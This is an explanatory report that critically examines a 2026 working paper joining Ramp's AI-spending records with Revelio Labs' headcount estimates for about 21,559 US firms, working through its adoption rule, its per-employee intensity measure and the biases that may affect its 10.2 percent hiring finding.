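# Linking Ramp spending data to Revelio Labs workforce records to measure AI adoption

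## The study and the two sets of records it joined

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* is an economics working paper, published on 30 June 2026, about what happens to employment at firms that start paying for generative AI. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, wrote it with Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, and Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Ramp had records of what its customers spent on AI, and Revelio Labs had monthly estimates of how many people worked at the same firms and in what jobs. They joined the two sets of records for 21,559 US firms, month by month from January 2021 to February 2026, to follow a firm's workforce before and after it began to buy AI.

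The researchers wanted to know whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer people, or reorganize and expand. Either is possible in theory, because AI can take over tasks that employees used to do, but it can also make a firm's product cheaper, bring in more customers and raise the value of the work that people still do. Studies inside single workplaces had mostly measured productivity, which does not show how employment will change, since a customer-service team that resolves more cases per hour may end up larger or smaller.

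Over the two years after they began paying for AI, the firms that spent the most on it per employee had on average 10.2 percent more staff, and 12.0 percent more entry-level staff, than similar firms that had not yet started. Firms that spent less per employee showed no statistically significant change in either number.

The 10.2 percent figure describes only the 1,664 firms that adopted AI at high intensity, about one in thirteen of the 21,559 firms studied. Of the rest, 3,969 adopted it at low intensity and 15,926 never adopted it by the study's definition. This is easy to miss in Kharazian's (2026) letter launching the paper, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*. Its first takeaway attributes the 10.2 percent to firms that adopt AI in general before adding that the high-intensity group accounts for all of it. Ramp's own site ran the letter under a milder title, *Companies hire more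 after AI adoption*.

### The two companies and their interests

Ramp, which started in 2019, issues corporate cards and provides software that companies use to approve and pay their bills. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), more than 70,000 organizations use it, and over $200 billion of purchases a year pass through it. According to Ramp's account of its data, most of that money moves through invoices rather than cards. Each transaction comes with an itemized receipt or bill, and Ramp's models extract the text. As a by-product, the business produces a very detailed record of line items, the single entries that show what a firm bought and for how much, whereas an ordinary card statement gives only the merchant and the total.

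Ramp's customers range from Visa and Shopify to dentists' offices, schools and churches, and fewer than a tenth are software startups. But they are an unusual group. Ramp describes them as high-growth and tech-forward, and has found that they grow faster than the average US business.

Revelio Labs gathers public online professional profiles, job postings, employee reviews and layoff notices, and sorts them into a common structure of companies, occupations and skills. It builds career histories from the profiles and adds them up to estimate how many people a firm employed in a given month. Throughout the study, "headcount" means this estimate. Revelio Labs sells its information as data products, through direct software connections and as custom research by its own labor economists.

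A paper like this one demonstrates Revelio Labs' product and builds Ramp's reputation. Revelio Labs published an article on the findings on its *AI & Work* page the same day, titled "The Companies Spending the Most on AI Are Also Spending the Most on Humans", and introduced an AI Labor Market Tracker four weeks later. Ramp does not sell its data, and Kharazian says he turns away the hedge funds that ask for it. He has written that Ramp's economics group aims to make the company the most credible source on how companies spend, and he has compared the effort to the think tanks that big banks set up partly to build their brands.

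Ramp also has reason to welcome a finding that its customers who buy the most AI go on to grow. Its business depends on other firms' spending, and Kharazian presents its customers as the firms that others should learn from. His letter uses the finding to advise owners who tried AI and saw no gains to "keep at it". This does not make the estimate wrong, but it gives readers reason to look closely at the economists' choices, especially since outsiders cannot simply rerun the work. Another team could buy workforce data from Revelio Labs, but not the firm-by-firm spending data. Ramp offers for download only its AI Index, a set of adoption rates by business size and sector.

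### The gap the link was meant to fill

Researchers could track factories' purchases of robots and computers because these were recorded as capital equipment. Firms buy generative AI as software subscriptions and as metered access for their own programs, and standard economic datasets do not record either separately. Kharazian and colleagues say this is why most research on AI and jobs has been done without knowing which firms use AI.

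The usual substitute is an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could help with. The most widely used scores date from 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, rated the tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the team counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Human raters and a language model judged each task, and the team combined these judgments into a score for each occupation.

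Exposure scores become outdated and depend on who does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that other researchers applied the same rules with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Results also vary by scoring method. Computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile of exposure on one index and the 88th on another.

Better rating might fix those problems, but it would not fix the most important one here, which is that scores are assigned to occupations, not firms. Suppose two accounting firms each employ the same mix of forty bookkeepers and auditors. One pays for AI tools for all its staff, and the other has bought none. Both firms have the same score, and it stays unchanged from 2021 to 2026, even when the first firm starts buying AI tools. A researcher who has only the scores cannot tell which firm adopted AI, or when.

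The best-known employment study of this kind has this limit. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Because they compared occupations within the same firm, a hiring freeze that affected everyone there equally could not have produced the result. But they could not check whether this relative decline occurred at the firms using AI, and they ended the paper by asking for better firm-level data on adoption.

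One of the three, Chandar (2025), has since argued in *AI and Labor Markets*, an essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that the scores work better than most people think, because the 2023 predictions closely match the occupations in which people later used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This is a fair defense of the scores as a guide to occupations, but even a perfect occupational score would not distinguish between the two accounting firms.

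Another approach is to ask firms directly, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) cites a comparison in which 7 percent of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent said they used it in some business function. Chandar wonders whether Walmart would say yes to the narrower question, and notes that only 16 percent of the firms in the Census Bureau's survey responded. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues in other departments use. The Economic Innovation Group warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that some workers do not know they are using AI.

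The wording problem stems from uncertainty about what adoption means. A firm might count as an adopter when one employee tries a chatbot, or only when a tenth of the staff use one every day. Castellacci complains that researchers write about adopting AI, using it, investing in it and innovating with it as if these were the same thing, and rarely say which one their data record. Spending data at least show clearly that a firm paid for AI.

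Stevens had already used Ramp's transactions to study firms that relied on online freelance marketplaces. These firms cut their freelance spending and bought more AI, adding about three cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut. This was direct evidence that firms were replacing freelancers with software, but Stevens could not tell from card and bill records whether the same firms were also hiring or losing employees of their own.

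Workforce records, by contrast, don't show whether a firm pays for AI. Researchers who have only profiles and job postings have counted a firm as an adopter if its postings or its employees' job descriptions mention AI. Chandar thinks this misses a meaningful share of use. For example, a firm can buy a chatbot subscription for its whole sales team without advertising for an AI specialist.

Kharazian presents the linked data as something academics had asked for. He wrote that a recent Stanford paper had said the ideal dataset would use business spend data and had cited Ramp's, but he did not name the paper. The phrase does appear in Chandar's essay, though Chandar endorses spending data less strongly. His ideal is a continuous index of how much AI each firm uses. He suggests counting tokens, the small units of text that models process, and adds that spending data "seems promising as well".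 He also points out that Ramp's data capture very little use of Google's Gemini and miss employees who work on personal chatbot accounts.

Other kinds of data can also fill the gap. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates adoption at public companies from their first use of OpenAI's enterprise product, which is precise for that vendor but leaves out the others. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched Denmark's official survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment. Their result is the opposite of Ramp's. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further behind their earlier employment path than non-adopters had, and the whole difference came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The countries, measures of adoption and comparisons all differ, so neither result refutes the other, but together they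 are reason enough to treat the title of Kharazian's letter as premature.

### A firm-by-month panel

The joined records form what economists call a panel, a table that follows the same units over time. Here the unit is a firm in a month. Three rows for an invented firm might look like this:

| Firm | Month | AI spending (from Ramp) | Headcount (from Revelio Labs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | August 2024 | $0 | 50 |
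| Firm A | September 2024 | $600 | 50 |
| Firm A | October 2024 | $640 | 51 |

Ramp supplies the purchase data in the table's third column, Revelio Labs supplies the staffing data in the fourth, and the economists match the two by firm and month. If they match a Ramp customer to the wrong company in Revelio's files, every row for that firm pairs one business's purchases with another's staff.

Firm A bought no AI in August and started in September, which counts as its adoption month if it also spends at least $100 in November. By October it had grown from 50 employees to 51, a rise of 2 percent. These three rows don't show whether Firm A would have made that hire anyway. To estimate that, the economists need rows for other firms in the same months, especially similar firms that had not yet started buying AI. The table also doesn't show who inside Firm A used the software or for what, so the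 new employee may never have used it.

A firm present for the whole period would contribute 62 rows, so 21,559 firms could contribute at most about 1.3 million. The actual number is lower because the economists use only months in which a firm was an active Ramp customer and met a minimum size. The panel ends in February 2026, four months before they published, because online profiles lag behind the job changes they record.

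Getting from receipts and profiles to an employment estimate takes eight steps:

1. Pick out the AI purchases among the line items on each firm's receipts and bills.
2. Add those purchases up for each firm in each month.
3. Date the month in which each firm adopted AI, and grade how intensively it did so by its early spending per employee.
4. Count each firm's employees in each month from online profiles, with weights for the kinds of workers whom profiles cover poorly.
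5. Match each Ramp customer to a single company in Revelio's records by its web domain.
6. Drop the firms and months with too little history, spending or staff to support a comparison.
7. Compare headcount at adopters with headcount at firms of the same intensity group that adopted later.
8. Check whether the two groups were already drifting apart before adoption, and average the monthly differences after it into one estimate.

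## Finding AI purchases in company spending

The study measures AI adoption by payments, so every later step depends on which payments the economists counted as AI. They began with payments that had cleared, including corporate card purchases and bills paid by bank transfer, which in the US usually goes through the ACH network. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study of freelance spending, reports that 66 percent of the spending in its Ramp data moved by bank transfer.

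Ramp then has to work out who received the money. Card networks label each seller with a code for its type of business, but Stevens found these codes too crude to identify merchants consistently. Ramp instead matches each payment to its own merchant database "where possible".

A merchant's name often does not show whether a purchase was for AI, since companies like Google also sell advertising and storage. The economists therefore need the line items from receipts and bills. Ramp says it has these for every transaction, but Kharazian and colleagues say they had line-item detail "when available" and do not report how often that was.

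The economists classify each purchase by its vendor and its line items, then add up the AI purchases for each firm in each month. Firm A, the invented company with 50 employees, spent $600 on AI in September 2024. Its records for that month might have looked like this:

| Paid by | Merchant | Line item | Amount | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | OpenAI | 16 ChatGPT seats | $480 | $480 |
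| Card | Anthropic | API credits | $120 | $120 |
| Bank transfer | Google Cloud | Storage and servers | $2,300 | $0 |
| Card | Restaurant | Client lunch | $85 | $0 |

The rules for adoption and intensity use only the $600 total, which could come from sixteen people chatting with a model or from one program calling it all day.

### What counts as AI

Kharazian and colleagues designed their classification to capture seven kinds of product:

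- foundational large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude
- GPU cloud, which is rented time on the chips that train and run AI models
- model serving and inference, meaning services that run models for a customer; Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) describes platforms of this kind that offer hundreds of models, many of them open-source
- coding agents, which write and edit software
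- API tokens, which a firm buys so that its own programs can use a model
- AI image and video generators
- AI search and research software

The seven categories overlap, because OpenAI sells both chat subscriptions and API tokens, but this isn't a problem as long as each dollar is counted once. The purchases they miss matter more. AI notetakers, which record and summarize meetings, don't fit any category, so a firm whose only AI purchase is a notetaker may appear to have no AI. Ramp reported in spring 2026 that these tools were spreading quickly among its customers.

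Outsiders cannot check which vendors the paper counts as AI vendors, because the list is not public. It appears in neither the paper nor the methodology of the Ramp AI Index, the monthly adoption measure from which the paper takes its classification. Ramp publishes separate adoption rates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, so those five are presumably on the list. In Ramp's 2026 analysis of heavy spenders, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Kharazian used what he called a "fairly narrow" definition of an AI vendor, which covered mainly the big model companies, infrastructure providers and some specialized AI firms. The paper also reports no accuracy test, such as a comparison with receipts that people had labeled by hand. Stevens's earlier study was easier to check because it counted only OpenAI and Anthropic. He left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because he could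 not reliably tell which payments to them were for AI.

### Five purchases

Firm A's ChatGPT seats are easy to identify as an AI purchase because OpenAI sells AI, so the merchant's name is enough even if nobody uploads a receipt. The published rules leave only the timing unclear. If Firm A paid for a year of seats at once, its records would show $5,760 in one month and nothing from OpenAI in the next eleven. Kharazian and colleagues do not mention spreading such payments over the months they cover. A firm must spend at least $100 on AI in three consecutive months to count as an adopter, so one with a single annual contract might never qualify.

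Suppose that $900 of the $2,300 Google Cloud bill was for calls to Gemini, Google's language model. API tokens are on the paper's list, so a line that names Gemini should count. If the bill gives only a total, no line identifies the $900 as AI spending. Ramp's instructions to customers suggest that bills often lack this detail. In *Set up AI Spend Management*, Ramp tells firms that want to track their Gemini use to connect an export of Google's billing records. It tells firms that use Bedrock, Amazon's model service, to give Ramp read-only access to their Amazon account.

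Kharazian and colleagues describe picking out AI line items, but they then define a firm's monthly total as its spending "at AI vendors". This leaves it unclear which purchases they count, even when a cloud bill is detailed. If they add up AI line items, Firm A's AI spending rises by $900. If they add up everything paid to AI vendors, it rises by $2,300 if Google is on the vendor list and by nothing if it isn't.

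Ramp has missed purchases like this before. Its first index, for March 2025, showed only 0.1 percent of Ramp customers paying Google for AI. Later that year, Ramp changed its method to capture more API use of Google's models. According to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, the change raised Google's share from 1–2 percent to about 4 percent.

Google also includes Gemini in Workspace, its package of email and office software, at no separate charge. A firm that uses Gemini this way has a receipt only for Workspace, so the rules miss it. Ramp acknowledges that it is probably missing many such businesses. The rules also miss firms that use AI features included in other software, such as the design tool Canva. It is unclear whether the rules count a firm that moves to a more expensive plan to get those features, since the receipt may name only the plan.

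Chatbot subscriptions that employees buy with their own money do not appear in Ramp's records, as Ramp acknowledges. A subscription charged to a company card counts as adoption, even if the employer never decided to adopt AI. It is unclear whether a subscription counts if the employee pays for it and is reimbursed, because Ramp's definition of adoption covers card, invoice and ACH transactions but does not mention reimbursements.

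Last, suppose that Firm A signs a $60,000 annual contract with Anthropic and pays it directly from its bank. The rules miss this payment too, because the data include only payments that Ramp processes. A firm must spend a minimum amount through Ramp each month to stay in the sample, but it can do so and still pay its largest software contracts some other way. Firm A would still count as an adopter because of its $600 of card purchases, but its AI spending would appear to be $12 per employee per month instead of $112, the true figure with the contract spread over the year.

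### Errors that hide adoption

Free tools, personal accounts, bundled AI tools and payments outside Ramp make firms appear to use less AI than they do. If Ramp's records never show enough AI spending, the economists class the firm as a never-adopter. This has a limited effect on the main result because that result does not use never-adopters for comparison.

Spending data can date a firm's AI adoption too late, which pushes the estimated effect of AI toward zero. Suppose Firm B's staff use free chatbots throughout 2024 and the firm starts paying in January 2025. The economists treat Firm B as a later adopter, so for 2024 they compare earlier adopters with it as though it did not use AI. Whether AI leads firms to hire or to cut jobs, Firm B is already doing so in 2024, and the gap between it and the earlier adopters looks too small. AI bundled with other software and employees' personal accounts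 bias the estimate in the same way.

Payments outside Ramp can also make AI appear to cause growth that it didn't. If a firm has paid for AI for a year and then moves its bills onto Ramp, it seems to adopt AI in the month it changed its payment system. Firms may well make that change when they are expanding, perhaps because they have just hired a finance chief, and the growth that follows would look like a result of AI. In its separate index of business spending, Ramp uses machine-learning models to remove the rise in recorded spending that comes from customers moving onto the platform. Kharazian and colleagues describe no such correction for AI spending. They require a few months of Ramp history before adoption, which helps with new customers but not with a firm that has used Ramp's cards for years and moves its invoices over later.

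Missing payments also lower a firm's measured AI intensity, as when Firm A's $112 looked like $12. The economists could then count a heavy user as a low-intensity adopter. If AI does lead heavy users to grow, this mistake would inflate the low-intensity group's result.

### Errors that invent adoption

Ramp's software can misclassify an ordinary purchase as AI spending. For example, a dinner at a restaurant called Mistral might be recorded as a payment to Mistral AI. A single error would rarely matter, because a firm counts as an adopter only if it has three consecutive months of AI spending. But a recurring error, such as a monthly fee from a vendor with a misleading name, could give a firm a false adoption month. There is no reason to expect these errors just before a firm grows, so they would mostly make the estimate less precise and bias it toward zero.

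AI that a firm buys to resell is a more serious problem. The payment is correctly classified as AI spending, but it does not show that the firm's own staff use AI. Cursor, a coding tool, is an extreme example. Kharazian has described it as built entirely on other companies' models, and its annual revenue grew from $1 million to $2 billion in 26 months. A business like that buys tokens as an input to its product, so its token bill rises with sales.

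Suppose a startup with ten employees launches an AI assistant for lawyers and starts paying $3,000 a month for tokens. It then hires five more people to serve its new customers. In the linked data, the startup adopts AI at $300 per employee per month, then grows by half. It would look the same as a firm that expanded because AI made its staff more productive, even though it hired because lawyers bought its product.

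The paper describes no step that removes such firms or separates the two kinds of spending, and receipts alone would rarely make that possible. Ramp has written that its customers' finance teams cannot tell how much of their AI bills belongs to the products they sell and how much to research and development. The economists have a partial safeguard because they compare high-intensity adopters only with firms that later adopt at high intensity, some of which will also be AI startups. But a startup tends to begin buying tokens around the time it launches its product, which is also when it needs more staff, so comparing it with a similar startup that has not yet launched would not remove the problem.

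### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp (2025) introduced the index on 14 April 2025, using data from more than 30,000 businesses, and presented it as a more timely and accurate alternative to surveys. The first reading, for March 2025, was 35.5 percent. OpenAI had 27 percent of businesses as customers, and Anthropic had 7.2 percent.

The index counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product or service. The paper uses the index's method for recognizing AI purchases but defines adoption more strictly, so their adoption rates are not interchangeable. For example, a firm that buys one $20 subscription in March and then cancels it is an adopter only in March under the index's definition, and never under the paper's.

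In June 2026 Ramp revised the index, adding spending per employee and a split between subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs. It also changed its tracking to capture more of what large organizations spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian said it was more useful to know how much businesses used AI because the share using it was "rapidly approaching 100%". The index has not supported that claim. Its latest reading, for October 2026, is 56.8 percent, which Ramp reports as a rise of one percentage point in a month.

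AI spending varies widely between firms. In September 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent was $9,567.53. Kharazian has presented the top 1 percent as advanced users that other firms can learn from. Some may be, but a company that sells an AI product could be in this group even if its staff don't use AI in any unusual way.

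Recent spending figures are also provisional because some transactions reach the dataset late. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian raised July's figure for the top 1 percent from about $7,400 to $8,000 for this reason. Late transactions should have little effect on the paper, which appeared four months after its data end.

All these percentages are shares of Ramp's customers, not of all US firms, but that qualification is easily lost. For example, the summary of *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis blog post that uses the index, says that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI.

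### Which version the paper used

Kharazian and colleagues cite the index without saying which version they used. Their list of products, like the revised index, treats coding agents and tokens as separate kinds of spending, and both the paper and the revised index measure AI spending per employee. These similarities make it somewhat more likely that they used the revised classification, but nothing published confirms it. Ramp revised the index in the same month that they published the paper, and Kharazian has mentioned early versions of the paper, so the economists may have classified the purchases before the revision was ready.

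The revision substantially changed the figures for individual vendors. Before it, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported April rates of 34.4 percent for Anthropic and 32.3 percent for OpenAI. Ramp's first revised figures were for May, with Anthropic up 2.5 points to 41 percent and OpenAI down 0.1 points to 39.5 percent. These imply revised April rates of about 38.5 percent for Anthropic and 39.6 percent for OpenAI. The new method therefore added roughly four points to Anthropic's April rate and seven to OpenAI's, putting OpenAI ahead in the month when Anthropic had reportedly overtaken it.

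The overall adoption rate hardly changed under the revised method, at least in the one month where the two series can be compared. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gave 44.8 percent for October 2025, up 0.9 points from September, which implies 43.9 percent for September under the old method. The revised index gives 55.9 percent for September 2026, up 12.1 points in a year, which implies 43.8 percent for September 2025. Some firms may have entered the count while others left it, but the old method does not seem to have missed many paying firms entirely.

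The choice of version is therefore likely to affect how much a firm appears to spend on AI more than whether it appears to pay for AI. For example, a firm might buy a few chatbot seats on a company card and pay for a large OpenAI contract by invoice. If only the revised method detects the contract, the firm could have the same adoption month under both methods but be classified as a low-intensity adopter under the old one and a high-intensity adopter under the revised one.

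## Dating a firm's adoption and grading its intensity

The economists used each firm's monthly AI spending to decide when it adopted AI and how heavily. They published the formulas for both, so anyone can work through them by hand without Ramp's data.

Kharazian and colleagues define a firm's adoption month, G, as follows:

G = min { t : AI(t) ≥ 100, AI(t+1) ≥ 100, AI(t+2) ≥ 100 }

AI(t) is the firm's AI spending in month t, in dollars. The economists date a firm's adoption to the first month of the first three-month stretch in which it spent at least $100 on AI every month. The firm counts as an adopter from then on, even if it stops buying AI.

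The economists wanted the three-month rule to exclude one-off experiments by employees and keep purchases that an organization makes steadily. The rule shows only that a firm kept paying for three months, so Kerravala (2026) is wrong to write in *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals* that it highlights companies that are successful with AI.

Firm C, an invented company with 20 employees, tries an AI tool once, starts and stops, and then settles into regular use:

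| Months | AI spending in each month |
|---|---|
| January and February 2024 | $0, $0 |
| March 2024 | $250 |
| April 2024 | $0 |
| May to July 2024 | $140, $160, $40 |
| August to October 2024 | $180, $220, $260 |
| November 2024 | $0 |
| December 2024 | $300 |
| January to May 2025 | $520, $560, $610, $640, $650 |

The $250 trial in March does not count because Firm C spent nothing in April. The run that starts in May fails because July's $40 is below $100. August, September and October all meet the threshold, so the adoption month is August 2024. Firm C spent nothing in November, perhaps because a bill arrived late, but it had already qualified.

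Other thresholds and other lengths of run would give different dates:

| Minimum monthly spending | Months in a row | Firm C's adoption month |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3 (the study's rule) | August 2024 |
| $1 | 3 | May 2024 |
| $500 | 3 | January 2025 |
| $100 | 1 | March 2024 |
| $100 | 6 | December 2024 |

The dates span ten months, and each is defensible. With a one-month run, the economists would date adoption to a trial that Firm C dropped. If they used a $500 threshold, they would count Firm C as being without AI in December 2024, although it had paid for AI on and off since May.

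The adoption date matters because the economists measure a firm's growth from the month before it. If they set the date too early, they average in months when the firm was barely using AI, and if they set it too late, they count some of AI's effect as growth before adoption. Kharazian and colleagues report no results for other thresholds or run lengths, so it is unclear how much the 10.2 percent figure depends on these choices.

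Treating adoption as permanent gives every firm a single start date, which the later comparison requires, but it also keeps firms that stop using AI in the average. If Firm C had canceled everything in November 2024, the economists would still have counted it as an adopter until the panel ended in February 2026. If AI affects hiring only while a firm uses it, such firms pull the estimate toward zero.

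Dating a firm's adoption also requires two further months of spending, so the latest possible adoption month in the panel is December 2025. A firm that spent seriously on AI for two months and then stopped does not count as an adopter.

The $100 minimum is the same for firms of every size. If four people at a five-person firm have $20 subscriptions, the firm spends $80 a month and doesn't qualify. A 500-person firm with five such subscriptions does qualify, even though 99 percent of its staff have none. Kharazian and colleagues describe the purchases they keep as "organization-level", but a few enthusiastic employees with company cards can bring a large firm up to the minimum.

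### Spending per employee

To grade how heavily a firm adopted AI, the economists average its AI spending over the first three months and divide by its headcount in the month before adoption:

AI intensity = [AI(G) + AI(G+1) + AI(G+2)] / [3 × headcount(G−1)]

The paper calls this figure PEPM, for "per employee per month". For two invented firms it works out as follows:

| | 12-person firm | 400-person firm |
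|---|---|---|
| AI spending in the adoption month | $300 | $900 |
| AI spending one month later | $420 | $1,200 |
| AI spending two months later | $480 | $1,500 |
| Average monthly AI spending | $400 | $1,200 |
| Headcount in the month before adoption | 12 | 400 |
| AI intensity | $33.33 | $3.00 |

The larger firm spends three times as much on AI, but its intensity is less than a tenth of the smaller firm's.

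The formula uses the first three months of adoption, so changing the adoption month also changes the intensity. Firm C averaged $220 a month from August to October 2024, which gives an intensity of $11 for each of its 20 employees. With a $1 threshold, its intensity would be $5.67, and with a $500 threshold it would be $28.17. A stricter dating rule generally makes firms look like heavier adopters because the three months begin after their spending has grown.

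The economists then ranked the adopters by intensity and split them into thirds. The top third, labeled high-intensity adopters, spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month. The other two thirds, grouped as low-intensity adopters, averaged $2.78.

Kharazian and colleagues give three reasons for choosing this measure. It correlated closely with buying more complex products, such as coding agents and API access, rather than simple chat subscriptions. It also let them grade a firm close to the time it adopted, without using its later spending, and they found that a firm's spending in the first three months predicted its spending two years later well. Dividing by pre-adoption headcount makes firms of different sizes comparable and keeps hiring after adoption from affecting the result.

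The last reason is a good one. Suppose the 12-person firm hires quickly and averages 16 employees over its first three months with AI. Dividing by 16 would lower its intensity from $33.33 to $25 because it had grown. This would tend to move fast-growing firms into the low-intensity group, which would hide any link between heavy AI use and growth.

There is less evidence for the other two reasons, because the paper gives no figures for either correlation. In his letter for Ramp, Kharazian concedes that spending per employee is "not necessarily the ideal way to describe great AI adoption" and says he chose it because it correlates with what he wanted to capture.

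The economists also tested total AI spending, AI's share of a firm's total spending, the number of AI vendors a firm used, and other measures they do not name. These measures could group firms quite differently. Ranking by total spending would put the 400-person firm above the 12-person one, while ranking by number of vendors would put a firm with a few seats each from OpenAI and Anthropic above a firm with one very large contract. AI's share of spending would depend on how much of a firm's other spending went through Ramp.

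Kharazian and colleagues do not report how headcount changed under these alternatives. Their stated reasons for choosing their measure are unrelated to the employment results, but when researchers try several measures and publish one, the published one may happen to be the one that gave the clearest answer. A table showing the main estimate under each measure would address that concern.

They also do not explain why they merged the bottom two thirds. This matters for their claim that the estimates point to a threshold, meaning AI spending has to reach a certain level before firms grow. With only two groups, a threshold looks the same as growth that rises steadily with spending. Separate results for the middle third would help tell the two apart.

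The groups are not exact thirds. The high group has 1,664 of the 5,633 adopters, or 29.5 percent, while a third would be about 1,878. The paper does not explain the difference, but the order of the steps may. The economists required only a headcount above zero before adoption to rank a firm, but a headcount of at least five to use its months in the estimates. If they ranked the firms before removing the smallest, they would have lost mostly high-intensity adopters, because dividing by a very small headcount gives a high score. Removing about 320 firms, all from the top third, would produce the published numbers.

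### Thirty dollars is an average

High-intensity adopters spent an average of roughly $30 per employee per month, but several reports of the study treat that figure as the minimum for being in the group. *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing* (Ellison, 2026) describes these firms as "spending roughly $30 or more". HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* (2026) correctly gives about $30 as the average, but only after a sentence about how low the "threshold" is, so readers could easily confuse the two. Kharazian's letter could cause the same confusion because it mentions a minimum threshold and the $30 figure in one paragraph.

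The figure is the average for the whole high group, so many of its firms must have spent less. Three firms that spent $9, $12 and $80 per employee would average $33.67, even though two of them spent far less than $30. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* correctly reports the number as an average, and Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the heaviest spenders with the bottom two thirds.

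Kharazian and colleagues do not publish the cut-off, and the two group averages show only that it lies between $2.78 and $33.67. It is probably well below the middle of that range, because a few heavy spenders pull up the high group's average. If intensity follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which most values are small and a few are very large, the two averages imply a cut-off of about $8. This estimate could be off by several dollars, but it suggests how misleading $30 may be.

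A cut-off that low would also weaken the link between high intensity and advanced tools. In the previous section's invented receipt, Firm A paid $30 a month for each ChatGPT seat. A firm that bought a seat for every employee would have an intensity of $30 and probably be in the high group, without paying for a coding agent or any tokens. Kharazian told HCAMag that many firms have only "a chatbot subscription here and there", which may describe the low group fairly. But Kharazian and colleagues also conclude that enterprise chat subscriptions do not seem to be enough to drive gains, and they cannot establish that from total spending. They could test it directly by comparing firms that bought only chat seats with firms that also bought coding agents or API access.

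### Small firms start with high scores

The paper does not discuss how its adoption rule sets a minimum intensity that depends on firm size. An adopter spends at least $100 in each of its first three months, so its starting intensity is at least $100 divided by its headcount. A 10-person firm starts at $10 or more per employee, while a 200-person firm can start at $0.50.

This fits the large difference in size between the groups. High-intensity adopters averaged 26.7 employees before adoption, and low-intensity adopters averaged 193.4. For a firm of the high group's average size, the lowest possible intensity is $3.75, which is above the low group's average of $2.78. Only firms with 36 or more employees can have an intensity that low. If the cut-off is near $8, every adopter with 12 or fewer employees is in the high group, regardless of how it uses AI.

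Multiplying each group's average headcount by its average intensity gives a rough estimate of total monthly spending per firm, about $900 for high-intensity adopters and $540 for low-intensity ones. By this estimate, the high group spent 1.7 times as much per firm and had about a seventh of the staff, so most of the twelvefold gap in intensity comes from the difference in headcount. Headcount may explain less of the gap than this suggests, because a few very large firms raise the low group's average. Across all adopters, the mean was 144.2 employees and the median was 46.8.

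Kharazian observes in his letter that small businesses are less likely to adopt AI but use it more intensely when they do. His explanation is that a small firm may have no engineering or finance team, so AI lets it do work it would otherwise have had to hire for. That may be true, but the rules would produce the same pattern even if employees at small and large firms used AI in the same way, because fewer small firms would reach $100 a month and those that did would start with high scores.

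Firm size alone cannot explain the 10.2 percent estimate, because the economists compare high-intensity adopters with later adopters from the same group, which are also mostly small. But size does make the contrast between high- and low-intensity adopters harder to interpret. Firms may grow after adopting AI only if they use it heavily, or only if they are small, regardless of how heavily they use it. Comparing high- and low-intensity adopters of similar size, such as those with 50 to 100 employees, could separate these explanations, but the economists report no such comparison.

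### An undercount in the month before adoption

The economists use headcount in the month before adoption as the denominator for intensity and as the baseline for measuring growth. An error in that number can therefore make a firm look like both a heavier AI user and a faster-growing firm.

Suppose Firm C has 20 employees throughout, but Revelio Labs' estimate for July 2024, the month before it adopts AI, is 16. The estimate then returns to the correct figure:

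| | Correct headcount | Undercount |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in the month before adoption | 20 | 16 |
| Average monthly AI spending | $220 | $220 |
| AI intensity | $11.00 | $13.75 |
| Later headcount | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent growth | 0 percent | 25 percent |

The undercount raises Firm C's intensity by 25 percent and makes the firm appear to grow by 25 percent when it didn't. If the July estimate were instead too high, at 25, Firm C's intensity would fall to $8.80 and the firm would appear to shrink by a fifth. Sorting firms by intensity therefore tends to put undercounted firms in the high group and overcounted firms in the low group. Economists call this kind of problem division bias.

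Real changes in staffing can have the same effect. If two people leave a ten-person firm just before it starts buying AI, its intensity is 25 percent higher than with all ten. When the firm fills the two jobs, it appears to have grown by a quarter since adoption, although it has only returned to its usual size.

The problem arises only if the error is temporary. If Revelio Labs always counts four in five of a firm's employees, the firm's measured intensity is still too high, but its measured growth rate is correct. A rise from 20 employees to 22 would appear as a rise from 16 to 17.6, which is also 10 percent.

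Comparing firms within the high group does not remove the bias, because each firm's intensity depends on its headcount in a different month. A firm that adopted in August 2024 may be in the group because its headcount was undercounted that July. A firm that adopted a year later may be there because of an undercount in July 2025, which does not affect its 2024 headcount. That later undercount would make the second firm seem to shrink as its adoption month approached, making the first firm's growth look even larger by comparison.

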